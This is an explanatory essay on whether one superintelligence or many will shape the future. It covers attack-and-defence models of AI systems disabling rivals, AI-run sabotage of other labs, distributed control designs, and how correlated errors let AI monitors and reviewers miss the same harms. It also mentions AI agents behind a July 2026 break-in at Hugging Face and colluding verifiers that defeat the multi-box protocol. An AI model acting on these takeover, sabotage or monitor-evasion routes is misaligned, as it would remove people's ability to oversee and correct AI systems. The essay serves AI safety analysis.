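If a balance among many systems would soon collapse, the choice between one and many is illusory, and people should concentrate on making sure that the eventual winner is a good one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future the *polarity problem*. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI system prepares an attack that would permanently disable its nearest rival. The rival begins preparing a defence as soon as it is able to. The outcome depends on three lengths of time: how far the rival lags behind the leader, how long the attack takes to prepare and how long the defence takes. The leader wins if

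attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the lag is 15 days, the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes three. The defence is ready on day 18, before the attack is complete, so both systems survive. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes six, the leader can strike before its rival has begun to prepare. The time the systems took to become powerful does not affect the result, because in the model it is the same for both and cancels out.

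Fairly small changes in the lag can reverse the result. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let each of the three times vary by a few days around its average. With an average lag of 15 days, and averages of 30 and three days for the other two times, the leader has about a 0.3% chance of winning. Doubling the average lag to 30 days raises that chance to about 75%.

The leading system wins if its rival needs longer to prepare a defence than the leader needs to attack, however small the lead. It also wins if its lead is longer than the time it needs to attack, even if the rival can prepare a defence quickly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions are fairly likely to hold, partly because attackers have an early advantage in finding software flaws. A deal between the two systems might avert the attack, but the leader could accept concessions and attack afterwards, so the rival has little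 reason to offer any.

When there are more systems, the leader has to defeat every rival and must divide its resources among the attacks. A system that isn't sure whether it is ahead must also account for the risk that another will strike first, which makes defence more worthwhile. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that more systems and more uncertainty about which is leading would both make a lasting balance more likely.

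They would welcome that, because they think several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. If each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would have a 90% chance of not sharing them. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would share them, and people might survive by joining a coalition with those systems. This reasoning holds only if the systems' values vary independently and the friendly tenth is strong enough to protect people. The two philosophers add that if the systems fought constantly, people could die as bystanders. In that case, it might be safer to take the risk once, with a single system.

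The model also assumes that a successful attack is final and that a completed defence works forever. A developer with offline backups and copies in several countries might recover from an attack that the model treats as decisive.

Millidge thinks one system is unlikely to win, though he holds this view weakly and warns against confident predictions. His main reason is that AI research seems to have diminishing returns. Each further improvement of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing power, and progress has been only roughly steady even though the resources going into the field have grown rapidly. A system that improved itself would probably face the same diminishing returns. It would also need more chips and electricity, which take months or years to obtain.

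A self-improving system would also have little time to use its lead. Training a successor often takes three to six months, so a leader in a close race might complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals began theirs. It would then have to turn its greater intelligence into control of the world just as quickly. Winning elections or buying up the market for chips would take too long. Sabotaging the other laboratories' computers would be faster, and Millidge suspects a superintelligence would be very good at it. He therefore advises developers to take that threat extremely seriously.

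Even without a decisive attack, a system with a small early advantage might grow until nobody could resist it. In strategy games, the player with the most land gets the most cities and soldiers, and uses them to take more land. Large human organisations tend to lose some of this advantage to poor communication and to members who pursue their own interests. AI systems might have neither problem, which would let the largest keep growing for longer.

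Millidge answers that the other players can see what is happening and unite against a leader. If the leader has 40% of all power and three rivals have 20% each, it can beat any of them separately but not all three together. This works only if the rivals unite before the leader passes half of the total and none of them is tempted away in the meantime. Wu (2022) adds in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that resisting a dominant power usually takes less time than becoming one. The outcome might still be unpleasant, because players in the games that Millidge describes usually end up in two evenly matched alliances that fight each other for the rest of the game.

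The same considerations complicate safety work, because measures that stop a hostile AI system from disabling its competitors would also stop a friendly one from disabling hostile competitors. Someone who thinks any single winner would be a disaster has a reason to want a close race, because the winner would have less time to make its advantage permanent.

### How long leads have lasted

There is some data on how long one developer stays ahead. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026. Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, and has compared Chinese models with American ones.

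| Gap | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's time at the top, from March 2023 | About a year |
| Time at the top for OpenAI's o1, the second-longest | Just over three months |
| Median time at the top | About seven weeks |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | Seven months on average, and between four and 14 |

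These figures fit Millidge's view better than the view that the first company to get ahead will stay ahead. Since GPT-4, no model has led for even half a year. But the figures make the race look more open than it is, because they track models rather than companies and so count a change of lead even when a company replaces its own leading model. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has also been American.

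The same delay can also mean a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Four months of progress added less than three points at the earlier pace and adds five at the later one. The measured gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 is eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

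More importantly, the data covers only one of the three times in the polarity model. A seven-week lead would be harmless if an attack took a year to prepare, but decisive if it took a few days. The leading models of 2024 to 2026 could not disable their rivals, so the frequent changes of leader do not show that a leader with that ability would also be overtaken.

Automated AI research could change the pattern by making each week of lead a larger advantage in capability. If two systems improve at the same steady rate, the size of that advantage depends on the lead in weeks divided by the time capability takes to double. With a doubling every six months, a seven-week lead puts the leader about 20% ahead in capability. With a doubling every week, the same lead would put it ahead by a factor of 128. Millidge's main condition for a single winner is that capability doubles in much less time than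 separates the leader from its nearest rival. He doubts that this will hold while every improvement requires months of retraining. But he accepts that a system might learn as it works, or improve the software around its neural network, which developers can change much faster than the network itself.

Automation might also slow the spread of ideas. Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, which helps weaker companies catch up. Wu recounts an argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that AI systems would keep their project's secrets better than human staff do. A company that had automated most of its research would have fewer researchers who could leave, and it could keep its best model for its own use instead of releasing it. Outsiders might then not know how far ahead it was, because they can only test models they have access to.

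### Whether secure power improves its holder

The August 2026 essay argues that if a person or small group with a loyal superintelligence does end up in command, people might have less to fear from them than history suggests. It disputes the saying that power corrupts, claiming instead that competition for power corrupts and that secure power "probably purifies".

The argument begins with the reasons rulers have done terrible things. Most needed their subjects' labour and money, and many expected rivals to kill them and their families if they ever lost power. They also took advice from people who were afraid to tell them the truth. Leopold II's regime in the Congo, for example, brutalised the population for rubber. A Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals to do it that he crippled production in later years.

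A ruler with secure command of a superintelligence would have none of these problems. The ruler would need nobody's labour, fear nobody's revenge, and could get an honest answer to any question. Making everybody rich would cost almost nothing, so even a ruler who cared only slightly about other people would do it. The ruler might also live for centuries and hear plenty of criticism. The essay predicts that most people in that position would grow kinder and eventually give others freedom and comfort, while keeping ample resources for their own projects.

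The essay puts the chance of good or very good outcomes under a single ruler at 90% to 99%, and the chance that the people most likely to gain control would produce something truly horrible at 1% to 10%. Its author calls these figures uncertain guesses. The author thinks a small group would be safer than one person, and would prefer to slow down or pause AI development if that were possible. The essay presents a single ruler as the least bad of the practical options.

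The essay came out of a debate with the writer cousin_it, who holds the more common view that rule by one person or a few would probably be terrible. One reader commented that the essay amounts to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". This reader argued that most harmful people hurt others whenever it brings them some small profit or pleasure, and aren't sadists who would accept a loss to do it. The author replied that profit would no longer matter to such a ruler, and that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism.

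That reply addresses rulers who exploit people for profit, but not those who do it for pleasure. A superintelligence could give its ruler unlimited goods without taking them from anybody, but some of what rulers want, such as sex, obedience and admiration, can only come from other people. According to the essay, Russian nobles seldom abused their serfs out of sadism, but sexual exploitation was probably not rare. Abundance would not remove the motive for sexual exploitation. The essay also lists a ruler's desire for adulation among the risks.

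The evidence for the optimistic forecast is also thin. The author's knowledge of serfdom comes entirely from asking AI models about it. More fundamentally, the essay sets aside the record of past dictators because none of them had secure and absolute power. By that standard, there are no good examples either. The forecast therefore rests on an inference from how ordinary people behave when they feel safe, and nobody has tested whether it holds for someone with no equals.

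The order of events is also a problem, because a ruler becomes secure only after winning a struggle that, as the author accepts, favours ruthless people and makes them worse. The new ruler could then immediately decide who may speak freely and tell the superintelligence to flatter instead of advising honestly. The author thinks a bad transition might last for years or even centuries before reflection had its effect. The argument also assumes that the superintelligence is loyal and honest, which nobody can yet verify.

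### Variety inside a single system

Millidge is inclined to think that one central system could generate for itself the variety that competition provides, though he has no firm answer. That variety is useful because even a well-meaning ruler with an honest adviser would make mistakes, and competition corrects mistakes without anybody having to plan it. Firms try many products, most of which fail, and customers choose among the rest. Local businesses know things about their customers that a distant head office does not. Variety also reduces shared risks, such as a single disease spreading through fields planted with only one variety of crop.

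AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game *StarCraft II*, is a partial precedent. Its developers trained a large league of agents that competed with one another, and the variety among them helped the program avoid settling too early on one way of playing. Yet the league belonged to a single training process with a single overall goal. A superintelligence could similarly run many internal teams with different approaches. It could even be more efficient than a market, where many companies waste money on the same bad idea because they don't know that others have already tried it.

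The system would find it harder to vary how it judges the results. If every team reports to the same evaluator, a mistake in the evaluator affects them all, and the system will keep abandoning good ideas for the same bad reason. To avoid this, it would have to support several evaluators that really disagree, and continue work that it judges worthless. Large companies find this difficult, and they seldom develop new businesses as well as independent founders do, partly because managers dislike products that threaten existing ones. Perfect loyalty within the system might remove that conflict of interest, but the system would still not know which of its assumptions were wrong.

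Besides producing alternatives, competition lets a company with better products put the market leader out of business, even if the leader doesn't agree that they are better. Internal critics can tell a central system that it is wrong, but the system still decides whether to listen. If it permanently gave some of them the power to overrule it, that would be a real check, and part of the design would then be distributed.

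## How distributed designs are meant to limit power

Having many AI systems limits power only if somebody can check each of them. Three kinds of design are supposed to ensure this, and they differ in who does the checking. (An *agent*, in the last row of the table, is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account.)

| Design | Who checks whom | What the checker must see | What the checker can do | What people must still trust |
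|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival providers | Companies and outside researchers check other companies' models | How the models behave, which requires real access to them | Publish faults, build defences, win customers away | That no company is hiding a far stronger system |
| Many bounded services | Services that test and criticise check services that propose | Plans, test results and the messages between services | Reject a plan, or cut off data and computing power | That nobody joins the services into one powerful agent |
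| Many agents under common rules | Monitors check every agent | Records of actions and messages, and who owns each agent | Fine, restrict or suspend an agent | The monitors, and whoever writes the rules |

### Rival providers

In *Plural AI* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that nearly everyone should have access to powerful AI from many competing sources. Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. He wants AI developers to use one another's models to look for faults in each other's work. He also thinks broad access helps people defend their own computer systems. He expects attacks on software to get worse at first, because attackers adapt quickly, but thinks defenders will have the advantage later.

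Plural AI does not require every company to release its weights. Naam considers several competing companies with closed models much safer than a single company, and sees open-weight models as further protection against monopoly. He also notes that many current attackers trick closed commercial models into helping them.

In a shorter essay, Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want a single system. He writes that fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. In the interview, he said he would reconsider if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

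This condition leaves out models that are harmless by themselves but would help a few hundred malicious people build weapons. Naam compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted to control in 1501, rather than to nuclear weapons. A reader of the essay replied that a wide variety of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would make nobody safer. Which comparison fits depends mostly on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Evidence that it doesn't might come too late to recall open-weight models.

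Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, reaches a similar position in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). He thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-behaved AI system. He argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not the virtue of its presidents. But he accepts that the technology now favours concentration. Personal computers spread computing beyond companies with giant machines, whereas AI improves with more computing power and so favours whoever can afford the largest data centres. Barak thinks people can still choose to distribute AI's power, provided they design for it from the start.

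A rival's ability to check a model also depends on access that the model's owner controls. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski recalls a policy that let Anthropic silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic dropped it after researchers complained. A company with that power could also mislead people testing its model, because they would be examining something different from what everyone else used.

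Konwinski sees safety as error correction. Medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, that would give independent scientists enough computing power to work on the most advanced AI. He admits that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. Its scientists could still find faults that those companies had missed, but they could not make the companies stop.

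Rivals are generally better at detecting misuse than at blocking it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, but OpenAI had to contain them. Rivals also cannot test a model that its owner keeps for internal use.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that superintelligence would be a mind with its own goals. AI developers mostly build products that perform tasks. A *service*, in Drexler's sense, delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. As developers automate more of their own work, they could produce a service for almost any task, including creating new services. Together, the services might then surpass humans at everything, even though no single one would.

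An AI service could have vast knowledge and still have a narrow goal. A translation system, for example, might translate better if it understood psychology, history and engineering as well as the best experts do, but its task would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. If developers train it for quality and efficiency, they also train it not to waste computation on things that would not improve its translations, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown.

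The parts of a distributed system could remain opaque. Developers would control them from outside by deciding what data each part receives, how much computing power it gets, which other services it can contact and whether it can change. Developers could also use equally capable AI to look for flaws in a plan before anyone carries it out.

An adviser needs more care, because it can affect the world by persuading people. Suppose an AI system recommends designs for a bridge, and its developers reward it according to how good the finished bridge is. Its expected reward is

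chance that the client accepts the design × value of the bridge if built.

Suppose an AI adviser is scored on actual results and proposes a design worth 80 points if the client accepts it. Its expected score is 8 points if the client has a 10% chance of accepting, and 72 if persuasion raises that chance to 90%. Drexler would score the advice only by what would happen if the client followed it. The design then earns 80 points however likely the client is to accept it, so the system gains nothing by manipulating the client. He warns that the market may reward manipulation anyway, since the most popular adviser may be the most seductive one.

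Drexler does not expect competition to force people to hand important decisions to AI. Armies and companies may let AI control their tactics, where speed matters most. Strategic decisions allow more time, so people can ask AI for several options and choose among them. People could also set the goals of AI research and monitor it without taking part in every step, so they would not slow it down.

This design divides capability more clearly than it divides control. Drexler considers his model compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, so one company could own every service and combine them as it pleased. He also lists ways services could cause harm, such as empowering bad actors or making it easier to build a dangerous general agent. He says further study is needed on how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

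Four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote in a follow-up that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. A single language model can translate, write programs and make plans. Its abilities no longer limit what it does, so any limit has to come from the permissions that developers give it. Some owners will also want a system without such limits. For example, someone who wants more money and little work may prefer one agent with an open-ended instruction to earn it over a hundred services that each need directions.

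### Many agents under common rules

General ability might also emerge from a network of agents before anyone intends it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call the result *patchwork AGI* in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper. In their example, one agent plans the work for a financial report, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. Together they produce a report that none could have produced alone.

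Cost encourages this division of labour, because a specialist is often good enough and cheaper than the most powerful model. Shared technical standards already help agents find and use one another. The network's ability might grow slowly, or jump when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks. Developers might not notice the change, because they test systems individually and each one might still fall well short of general intelligence.

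Tomašev and colleagues propose watching the network for several signs:

- Groups of agents regularly solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence.
- New combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability.
- A stable cluster of agents forms that exchanges far more information than the rest, which the paper terms an "intelligence core".

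A sudden improvement would be more worrying if the agents were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. The paper gives no numerical thresholds for concluding that patchwork AGI has arrived, and suggests following trends in case there is no clear moment of arrival. Agents copy themselves, create sub-agents and disappear, which makes a stable cluster harder to identify. An observer would also need records from many companies that may not want to share them.

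The proposed protection has four layers.

- *Market design* sets the conditions under which agents deal with one another. Agents work in an environment with controlled connections to the outside, under an identity tied to a legal owner. They may have to deposit money that they lose if they cause harm, and automatic circuit breakers pause activity that grows too fast.
- *Baseline agent safety* covers each agent before it enters. It must resist manipulation, for example, and stop when an authorised person tells it to.
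- *Monitoring and oversight* looks for dangers that the rules did not foresee. Human overseers can investigate and intervene, with help from AI.
- *Regulation* adds outside authority, such as legal liability, compulsory insurance and measures against any group of agents that gains too much power.

Four layers of safeguards that each miss one harmful act in ten would together let through one in 10,000, but only if their failures are independent. The agents are useful because they can affect the real world, and every connection that lets them do so is a possible escape route. Requiring people to approve important actions may not work for long, because agents could produce requests faster than anyone can read them. Tomašev and colleagues describe many of the measures as still undeveloped.

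Supporters of distributed designs are optimistic mainly because they think people can regulate what agents do to one another more easily than what happens inside a single opaque mind. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. It proposes a public list of rules that states who must do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they don't. A monitoring program, the Oracle, looks for violations in the agents' action logs and messages, so nobody has to work out an agent's reasons from its weights. When the Oracle finds a violation, a second program, the Controller, warns, fines or suspends the agent. Good behaviour can return the agent to active status.

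In this scheme, an agent obeys because breaking a rule would leave it worse off, so the sanction *S* must be larger than the gain *g* from breaking the rule. Suppose an agent saves 10 units by skipping a safety check. A fine of 12 removes the incentive if the Oracle catches every violation, as the paper's proof assumes. If the Oracle catches only half of them, the expected fine is 6 and the agent still gains by skipping the check. The fine would then have to exceed 20, which is *g* divided by the chance of detection.

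The proof covers an agent that breaks the rules alone, so it does not rule out collusion. It also holds only if a sanction can outweigh what the agent gains by breaking the rules. An agent that could take permanent control would gain more than any fine could take away, and once in control it could refuse to pay. The Controller would have to block such an action beforehand.

The two papers also disagree about secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues publish every rule and penalty, so that agents can predict the consequences of their actions and outsiders can audit the system. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers for intervention secret, because capable agents would otherwise stay just below the threshold. The two approaches can be combined, as when a tax authority publishes the tax code but not how it selects people for an audit.

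### Separating powers over one decision

Rules are easier to enforce if no agent judges its own work. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, uses "logic monopoly" for an arrangement in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result. As a remedy, Ruan proposes a separation of powers like that in a state. A legislative branch sets the limits of the task, an executive branch performs it on hardware that can prove which program ran, and an adjudicating branch checks the result before anyone can use it.

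The proposal is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from the foundation behind the blockchain and digital token the design would use. Its main example, an international financial settlement, is only a design on paper. But the separation itself does not need a blockchain, as a change to a power grid can show.

Suppose two parallel lines bring electricity to a city. Each can safely carry 1,000 megawatts, and together they now carry 900. An AI system proposes raising the total to 1,200 during a heatwave, so that the city can buy cheaper power from another region. The proposal has to pass through four systems.

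| System | What it sees | What it can do | What the separation prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Forecasts and a simulation of the grid | Write a plan | A bad plan has no effect by itself, because its author cannot operate the grid |
| Reviewing, from another provider | The plan and the original grid data | Run its own tests and reject the plan | The proposer cannot grade its own work or leave out awkward data |
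| Approving, under the duty engineer | The plan, the review and the safety rules | Sign one exact version for a limited time | Nobody can swap in a different plan after the review |
| Executing | The signed plan and live measurements | Apply the plan in small steps, or stop and reverse it | Approval does not force a dangerous change through if conditions differ from the forecast |

In normal conditions, each line would carry 600 megawatts, well within its limit. The reviewing system simulates the loss of one line and finds that the other would have to carry all 1,200 megawatts, which could black out the city, so it rejects the plan. The proposing system then submits a plan for a total of 950 megawatts, which one line could carry alone, and the approving system signs it. The executing system raises the flow gradually and would stop if a line became hotter than expected.

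A proposing system with a secret loyalty to an attacker would have to get its plan past a reviewer that has separate data. A corrupted executing system could refuse to act or act badly within the signed plan, but it could not carry out a new plan, because the grid's equipment accepts only signed instructions.

The four systems would still fail together if they shared the same false information. For example, if one line had deteriorated and could carry only 800 megawatts, but every system relied on an old record, all four would let the plan through. Four stages are also too slow for a fault that spreads in seconds. Engineers would have to approve some emergency responses in advance and let the executing system decide when to use them, which would give that system more power with each response they approved.

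### Superintelligences that examine one another

In the grid example, the duty engineer can still follow the reasons for rejecting a plan, but might not be able to follow those of a superintelligent reviewer. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) therefore proposes leaving the checking entirely to superintelligences.

The protocol keeps several very different superintelligences in isolation, unable to communicate with people or directly with one another. Each can change itself if the others approve, and can submit a proof that its goals match what people mean by "aligned". The others judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts. Judges gain reputation for correct judgments and lose it for wrong ones. A system with a high reputation can be released if enough other trusted systems accept its proof.

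Since no human decides which judgments are correct, the protocol relies on agreement. Negozio compares the method to questioning students who say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. If the professor asks each of them separately which tyre was flat, the truthful ones will agree and the liars probably won't.

If honest systems judge each claim wrongly 10% of the time, independently of one another, two of them will agree on 82% of claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on only 50%. With ten systems and 500 claims, a rule that accepts only systems that agree with one another at least two-thirds of the time would then have a more than 99% chance of accepting all the honest systems and no others.

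The 50% assumption is doubtful. The tyre question has four possible answers, but a verdict on a proof is either yes or no. Two dishonest systems with the same goal of getting every proof accepted could always agree by voting yes, without exchanging a message. The protocol also requires real diversity, secure isolation and a tendency for very intelligent minds to converge on the truth. Negozio doesn't claim to show how to produce any of these. Using more boxes also creates more chances for a system to escape.

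### Whoever writes the rules

The grid's equipment carries out any instruction with the right signature, so whoever issues the signing keys could authorise any instruction. The same problem arises wherever many agents share rules. Whoever registers the agents' identities can exclude a competitor, and whoever edits the rules can permit their own misconduct. If the monitors have to be about as capable as the agents they watch, the monitoring body will also need some of the most powerful AI. The distributed design might then have shifted central power to the parties that perform these functions.

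Tomašev and colleagues accept that their design needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might capture it. Whoever captured it could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon. They suggest having several independent oversight bodies, and licensed private auditors that compete with one another. They treat keeping the governors accountable as an unsolved problem.

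Ruan proposes placing overseers and the agents they oversee in separate institutions, and taxing growing concentrations of power. But somebody has to define the institutions and set the tax. Pierucci and colleagues rely more on openness. Public rules and complete logs would let outsiders discover whether the rule-writer was favouring somebody, though they would still need some way to remove the rule-writer.

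*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a system in which nobody has the sole right to make rules. It treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. Authority would be spread among these four and across several levels, as in a federal country, so that each could restrain the others. This answers the objection more directly than better software does, but it depends on institutions that already divide power, which is why the paper limits its proposal to liberal democracies with market economies.

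The internet, Konwinski's favourite precedent, has no central owner. Its designers published standards that anyone could use without permission, so no company could keep new users out. A network like this has no central authority that someone could capture, but it also has nobody to enforce its rules, and its openness would make it hard to expel a dangerous agent.

The danger posed by an enforcement body would depend on its powers. One that could suspend agents but not direct them would hold less power than a single superintelligent system. It could still demand obedience by threatening to suspend any agent that refused, unless a court could quickly reverse its decisions or the agents' owners could move to another network.

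## When many AI systems fail together

Distributed designs rely on one system to catch what another misses. Adding more systems gives much more protection only if they tend to miss different things, and most evidence so far suggests that AI models often miss the same things.

### How joint failures add up

Suppose three AI reviewers examine every action that an agent proposes, and any one of them can block it. Each reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake is no clue to whether the others made it too, all three miss

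0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of harmful actions.

Now suppose that in 30% of cases the reviewers share a blind spot, perhaps because they learned from the same text, and either all catch the action or all miss it. In those cases three reviewers are worth only one. The joint miss rate becomes

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0307, or about 3.1%.

That is 31 times as many harmful actions, although each reviewer is exactly as good as before. Someone who tested the reviewers one at a time would not notice the difference.

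| Arrangement | Harmful actions that every reviewer misses |
|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers | 0.10% |
| Three reviewers that act as one in 30% of cases | 3.07% |
| The same, with a fourth reviewer | 3.01% |
| Three again, but each misses only 5% | 1.51% |
| Three again, but they act as one in only 10% of cases | 1.09% |

A fourth reviewer hardly helps, and even a hundred would leave 3%. Improving the reviewers or reducing what they have in common is much more useful.

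The voting rule matters too. If two of the three reviewers must object to block an action, 2.8% of harmful actions get through even when the reviewers are independent. Letting any one reviewer block an action catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, the three together block about 14%. Some of the studies below measure majority votes, so their results may understate how many harmful actions a single-reviewer veto could catch.

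### Programs written separately

Engineers met this problem long before language models. One way to make software reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately and take a vote among the programs' outputs, which works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities, who were not allowed to discuss the work, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

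Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were subtle mistakes in geometry. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer looked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

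The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so keeping the students apart had not prevented them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

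Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

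Voting in groups of three still helped, cutting average failures from 387 for a single program to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, and the remaining failures seem to be mostly mistakes that programs shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar partial benefit across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain they would have brought if they had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or instructions.

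### Language models that make the same mistakes

The same pattern appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

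The 33% baseline assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong answers, which is rarely true. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, which estimates from other models how often two wrong answers to each question match. The stricter baseline helps explain why models err together, but a shared mistake is just as harmful to someone relying on a vote when the wrong answer was an especially likely one.

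In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes missed a right answer that one or more models had given.

Statisticians measure this kind of overlap by asking how many independent opinions a group is worth. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is about as precise as the average of

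*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty such models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than about 1.7. Thirty answers from the same model were typically worth between 1.1 and 1.3. The answers did vary at random, but they varied around the same wrong value.

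*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are worth about 1.6 independent ones. That calculation appears to count agreement on right answers as overlap, so it probably exaggerates the problem. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gives a more encouraging result. On 500 everyday calculations, the correlation between whether one model was right and whether another was ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The models' failures overlapped, but no two models failed on nearly the same questions.

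Better models seem to have more errors in common. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they had the same developer, the same basic design or a similar size. After accounting for these factors, they found that more accurate models still agreed more often on wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Their measure accounts for how often two accurate models would agree because both are right. Nobody has established the cause, and the models in both studies are well behind those of late 2026. But if the trend continues, the models best able to check a superintelligence would also be the most likely to make the same mistakes as one another.

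Buying from two suppliers isn't enough to prevent AI systems from failing together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says that having different suppliers is weak evidence of independence, because developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes adapt the same underlying models. It recommends measuring the overlap directly, and again after every update.

Overlap can also affect people who deal with many separate institutions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the agreement between the models may be justified, since some applicants suit a job better than others. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low has little to gain from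 trying another firm.

### Models as judges of other models

AI companies increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade the answers of 39 models without access to the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, even after the researchers controlled for the model's actual accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

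Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without favouritism. A judge that would give the same wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it. Their judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. In the reviewer example, this is the 30% of cases in which three reviewers are no better than one. Similarly, a monitor that makes the same mistake as the agent will not report it.

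These tests used exam questions, which the judge had to be able to answer itself in order to grade the responses. Some work is easier to check than to produce. A judge that can run a program to see whether it crashes relies less on its own judgement, so similarity may do less harm in such cases.

### Copies in the Hugging Face incident

There is much less evidence on shared misconduct than on shared mistakes. The most detailed case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

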